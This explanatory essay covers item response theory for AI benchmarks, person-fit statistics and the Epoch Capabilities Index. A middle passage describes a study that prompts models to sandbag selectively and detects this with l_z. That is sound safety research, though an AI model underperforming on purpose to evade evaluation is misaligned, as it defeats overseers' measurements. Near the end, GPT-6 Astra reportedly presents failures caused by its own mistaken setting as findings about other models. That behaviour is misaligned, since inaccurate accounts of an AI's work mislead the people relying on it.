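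A more serious problem is that the 120 chatbot attempts came from only six chatbots, and attempts by the same chatbot share its strengths and weaknesses. Each student in the placebo groups was a different person, so the test can't show how often a group of repeated attempts would produce false alarms. Combining the chatbots is also questionable, because *Applying IRT to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI* found that chatbots differ in their reasoning profiles. Zeinfeld and colleagues add that the newer chatbots may have seen the questions in training.

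*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) objects to such comparisons in general, arguing that scores for people and language models are comparable only if the items measure the same thing in both. Widespread differential item functioning (DIF) would be evidence that they don't, though individual questions could still show where people and models differ.

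The small number of models is the main obstacle to comparing developers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* compares 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, because no other named developer had enough models for a stable comparison of items. On average, models in both groups pass nearly 90% of the items. For an item that 88% of each group passes, the standard error of the shift in difficulty between the groups is at least 1.1 logits, so only a shift of more than about 2.2 logits would be statistically significant.

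None of these studies compares scaffolds or families of video generators. To compare scaffolds, an evaluator could run the same language models in two scaffolds, as the translation study did with two language versions, and look for tasks that one scaffold makes unusually hard. Families of video generators can't be paired this way, and PhysVidBench's 12 generators would be too few for a test between families.

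### Passing hard items and failing easy ones

Evaluators can use DIF to find unusual items and person-fit statistics to find unusual test-takers. The most common person-fit statistic, l_z, measures how probable a pattern of passes and failures is at the test-taker's estimated ability. Write x = 1 for a pass, x = 0 for a failure and P for the predicted chance of passing. Then

l = Σ(x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P))

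l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of passing each of five easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of five hard ones. The table shows two ways it could pass five of the ten.

| Items passed | l | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| All five easy items | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Three easy items and two hard ones | −9.8 | −3.2 |

The Rasch model gives both patterns the same ability estimate because their totals are equal. The second pattern's strongly negative l_z shows that it is very unlikely if the Rasch model's predictions are right.

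*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses l_z to look for sandbagging, deliberately behaving differently in a test. The researchers told language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some were told to do this on all 196 HarmBench items, others only in their weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers then flagged any run whose l_z was below that of 90% of ordinary language models.

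| Where the language model became more cautious | Flagged by l_z |
|---|---|
| In its weakest category | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase | 97% |
| On every item | 35% |

A language model that becomes more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability to refuse. The researchers caught 84% of these cases by comparing the model's new ability estimate with an earlier one. The two checks together caught at least 94% of each kind of case. The models tested were only following a prompt, so models trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

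The researchers took their cutoff from the results of 171 language models instead of a standard statistical table. This avoids the problem, described in *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), that l_z doesn't follow the standard normal distribution when the ability estimate comes from the same answers.

The cutoff flags 10% of ordinary language models by design. If 2% of language models sandbagged selectively and the check caught 90% of them, only about 16% of the flagged models would be sandbagging. The rest could include specialists, whose unusual training may make them fail items that are easy for most other models. A low l_z is therefore a reason to examine a model's answers, not proof of deception.

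Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger and more extensively trained versions of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM still made mistakes on questions that people considered easy. The newer versions also gave wrong answers to questions that earlier ones had avoided. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more recent model, still failed some of METR's tasks that take people less than 15 minutes.

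In these two cases, "easy" means easy for people, but person-fit statistics usually estimate difficulty from other AI systems' results. A question that is easy for people but hard for most language models shows DIF between the two groups. A language model that fails it is typical of its group, so its l_z may be unremarkable.

In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 71 language models on medical questions. They distinguish models whose results depend on a question's difficulty from those that respond in much the same way to easy and hard questions. A model of the second kind can have an ordinary total score while failing many easy questions.

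Strong systems should also fail a few easy items by chance. A system with a 98% chance of passing each of 500 easy items fails about ten of them on average. Repeating the failed items can separate these chance failures from specific weaknesses. At a 98% success rate, a system would fail a repeated item five more times in a row about three times in a billion. If that happens, either the item is much harder for that system than its estimated difficulty suggests, or the scoring rule is rejecting correct answers.

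## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale for general capability

Repeated attempts can show that a system has a particular weakness, but judging general competence requires results from many benchmarks. Those results are hard to combine, because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks and the leading models soon score close to 100% on older ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, addresses both problems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and whole benchmarks on one scale.

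Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its index value), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model from the first section, with a benchmark in place of an item and the slope in place of discrimination.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML's slope is 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. The same rise takes about 13 points on ARC-AGI, where the slope is 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. So ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one.

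### Linking benchmarks that no model has taken together

Two models with one benchmark in common are enough to illustrate how the index connects results. The scores below are invented.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90% | 50% | No result |
| Model Q | No result | 73% | 27% |

If every slope is 0.1, then 10 index points equal one logit. P scored 90% on benchmark 1, which puts it 22 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 50% on benchmark 2, which puts it level with that one. Benchmark 2 is therefore 22 points harder than benchmark 1. Q is 10 points above benchmark 2 and 10 below benchmark 3, so benchmark 3 is 20 points harder than benchmark 2 and 42 points harder than benchmark 1, although neither model took both benchmarks 1 and 3. Q is 10 points more capable than P, and the formula predicts that Q would score about 96% on benchmark 1.

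In practice Epoch has to estimate the slopes too, so it needs many more models per benchmark, and errors build up along a chain of comparisons.

Scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave the expected scores unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An index value has no meaning by itself, but a gap of 10 points is half the distance between those two models.

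### Why a high score on an easy benchmark adds little

In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best fit. For each AI model, Epoch publishes the average of the plausible capability values, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

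The method allows for scores that scatter around the curve. Write μ for the expected score and σ for the benchmark's noise, which Epoch estimates separately for each benchmark. Then

standard deviation of the score = 2σ × √(μ(1 − μ))

Suppose a model's true index value is either 150 or 160, with equal probability. The model takes an easy benchmark of difficulty 120 and a hard one of difficulty 160, both with slope 0.1 and noise 0.1. Epoch's formulas, applied to each result separately, give the last column of the table.

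| Benchmark | Expected at 150 | Expected at 160 | Actual score | Chance that the model is at 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 98% | 98% | 44% |
| Easy | 95% | 98% | 99% | 56% |
| Hard | 27% | 50% | 50% | 94% |

A score of 99% on the easy benchmark changes the estimate very little, because a model at 150 could easily have achieved it. A score of 50% on the hard benchmark almost determines the estimate. A score of 98% on the easy benchmark is slight evidence against 160, since a model at that level would usually score higher.

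Perfect scores are an exception, because an arbitrary choice about how to adjust them can make an easy benchmark matter more than it should. Epoch's statistical distribution cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. In the example, the chance that the model is at 160 would rise to 87% after a perfect score on the easy benchmark. That chance would be 56% if Epoch changed perfect scores to 99% instead, and 97% if it changed them to 99.99%. Tim H (2026) pointed out this weakness in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, a week after the new method came out.

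Epoch also includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. This excludes models whose only results are on benchmarks far too easy or far too hard for them. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 100%.

### Tests of the scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers took part.

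One capability value per model summarized the scores well. On average it explained 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. However, the method was fitted to these same scores, so the figures do not measure how well it would predict new results.

Comparing the index with METR's time horizons was a more independent test. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, then predicted the horizons of the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Combining benchmarks therefore helps, but newer models usually do better on almost every measure, so part of the agreement would appear even if the index and the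 horizons measured different skills.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the scale could detect a sudden acceleration in progress. In simulations, it detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. On the real data, the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, though the false alarm rate makes this weak evidence by itself. Epoch AI later reported that the best index value had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

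The method inherits problems from its benchmarks. If a developer splits one benchmark into two similar halves, its results count twice without any new data. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain, and Ho and colleagues think they are probably too high, because most models still score near zero on those benchmarks. An item-level analysis would avoid the double counting, but many developers publish only total scores.

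### Current scores

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI tries to choose ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. It warns that a highly specialized model can score low on the index even if it is very good in its own field, and that developers can raise their models' index scores by training for particular benchmarks.

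Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November. The October issue, by Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed the leading models before that:

| Model | Index value |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |
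| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 |

The Bayesian method can turn such differences into probabilities. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These figures depend on the assumption that one scale applies to every model and benchmark. They do not account for the fact that another model might rank higher on a different set of 41 benchmarks.

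Values also change when the models stay the same. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, both lower than in the table. Epoch refits the whole scale when it adds results, which especially affects values far above the two fixed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If new data shrank the estimated gap between those two by 10%, a model at 170 would move to about 172. The gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 changed by only a point, so comparisons within one edition of the index are safer than comparisons between editions.

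Lee's figures for separate fields show differences that the overall score does not. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, compared with 167 for Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A software company could therefore reasonably have preferred Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

### Sixteen questions that predict 112 tasks

The best argument for a single scale is that results on some tasks predict results on very different ones. Psychologists found this pattern in human test scores and called the ability behind it a general factor. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, looked for the same pattern in language models using WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to 109,564 items. The items come from 163 tasks, including mathematics, programming and specialist knowledge.

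Their statistical model gives each language model a general ability g and several narrower abilities:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(g + s − b)))

Here a is the item's discrimination, b is its difficulty, and s is the sum of the model's narrower abilities, each weighted by how much the item depends on it.

The test worked as follows:

1. Krumdick and colleagues fitted the item properties to all the answers of 55 language models.
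2. They gave each of the other ten models a few items, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers.
3. They estimated the new model's abilities and predicted its scores on 112 tasks from which it had answered nothing.
4. They repeated this with 20 random divisions of the models.

The predictions were off by an average of less than 7 percentage points after 16 items and less than 6 after 128. Krumdick and colleagues also took the length of each item into account, which cut the text a model had to process to reach the 7-point error from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

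Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. Each task's score came from 128 items, so chance alone can produce an average error of up to about 3.5 points. The predictions are therefore better than the 7-point error suggests, and they are strong evidence that the models' abilities overlap heavily.

These results are weaker evidence for using only one number. The version with several abilities predicted better than a version with one, so the narrower abilities contained useful information. Krumdick and colleagues also knew from the other 55 models how hard every item was, which an evaluator would not know for a new kind of work. Their models ranged from very small ones to leading commercial systems, and a general factor is easiest to see across such a wide range. An average error of 7 points is also large for choosing between leading agents, since the best four on CWE-bench were only 3 points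 apart.

The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. A preliminary analysis suggests that the results apply to them too.

### A second dimension in the scores

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains in benchmark scores after removing the general factor. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then further sums that are uncorrelated with the first. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it resembles general capability.

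A second component was just large enough to stand out from random noise. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Before the analysis, Epoch filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the pattern look more regular than it was.

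Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that newer Claude models did better at software than their general values implied, as most earlier generations had. The gap in mathematics had narrowed, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general values.

Neither component explains why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch describes two possibilities. In what it calls the "deep" case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

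Both cases can produce the same correlations. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers improve both every year. If this improvement makes models differ twice as much in each skill as all other factors combined, the correlation between the skills is 0.8 across all models but zero among models released at the same time.

In the deep case, models with a higher index value should also do better on a new kind of task outside the benchmarks, but in the contingent case they might not if no developer had trained for that task. The second component is weak evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents did not make its models equally good at mathematics. Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that none of them saw in training, but outsiders rarely know what the training data contained.

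### Adding people to the scale

The limits of a single capability score are clearer when the comparison includes people. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, on which many models do poorly. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, skilled people without specialist training score about 22%, slightly below chance, while the best models score about 95%. The two-parameter model ranks test-takers in the same order on every benchmark, so it can't put people ahead on the puzzles and models ahead on the science questions, whatever scores it assigns them. This is the same problem as differential item functioning, but for whole benchmarks instead of single items.

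Researchers who added human results to the index in 2026 therefore replaced the single capability with four skills: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. They named each skill after the benchmarks that depended on it most. In this four-skill version, the leading models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge. In abstract reasoning, they were probably ahead of the average person but behind experts.

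The four-skill version predicted omitted scores much better than a single scale did, although that comparison included the human results, which a single scale handles worst. It also needed more assumptions, because only 6% of the possible scores existed and repeated fits without those assumptions produced different sets of skills. The researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on agent tasks. The data clearly require more than one dimension once people are included, but they do not show that there are exactly four.

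### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch also tested models on the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October 2026 version, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including designing graphics, researching AI data centres and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

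People graded the results against the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch could hand over the task only to a model that scored 100%.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the index.

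Strict grading could explain why no model fully passed a task. Suppose each task has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time. It would fully pass only about 2% of tasks and have an 81% chance of fully passing none of the 11. The outcome also depends on whose standard Epoch applies, since two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as an outside contractor did. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and removing tasks that models can do makes a result of zero more likely.

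Strict grading cannot explain the 17-point gap between the two leading models, because both faced the same requirements. Difficulty alone cannot explain it either, because it could lower the scores of two equally capable models but not create a gap between them.

A gap between 82% and 65% is about 0.9 logits. That is about 4 index points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and about 11 on one with WeirdML's. Two models that "roughly tie" could still differ by a small part of that amount, and chance could account for some of the rest. If the difference between the two models typically varies by 30 percentage points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 17-point gap is just under two standard errors.

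The kind of task most plausibly explains what remains. Hong and colleagues found, as METR did, that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that supplied the experiment and tested only the analysis would not have exposed this mistake.

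Comparing the two versions of the test supports this explanation. From October to November, the leading Claude model's score rose from 65% to 82%, while the leading GPT model's stayed at 65%, even though both newer models had reached the top of the index. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, the GPT model's benchmark progress did not carry over to Epoch's work, and either the Claude model's did or its developers improved it separately at this kind of work.

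The average scores are not enough to decide this, because the requirements differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues note that a model may meet 65% of them mainly by meeting the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research topics but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Epoch could test the explanation by comparing the two models on each requirement. If Fable 5.2's lead is concentrated in requirements that call for judgment, the kind of task matters. If the lead, measured in logits, is about the same on every kind of requirement, the index has probably underestimated Fable 5.2 relative to GPT-6.2 Astra.
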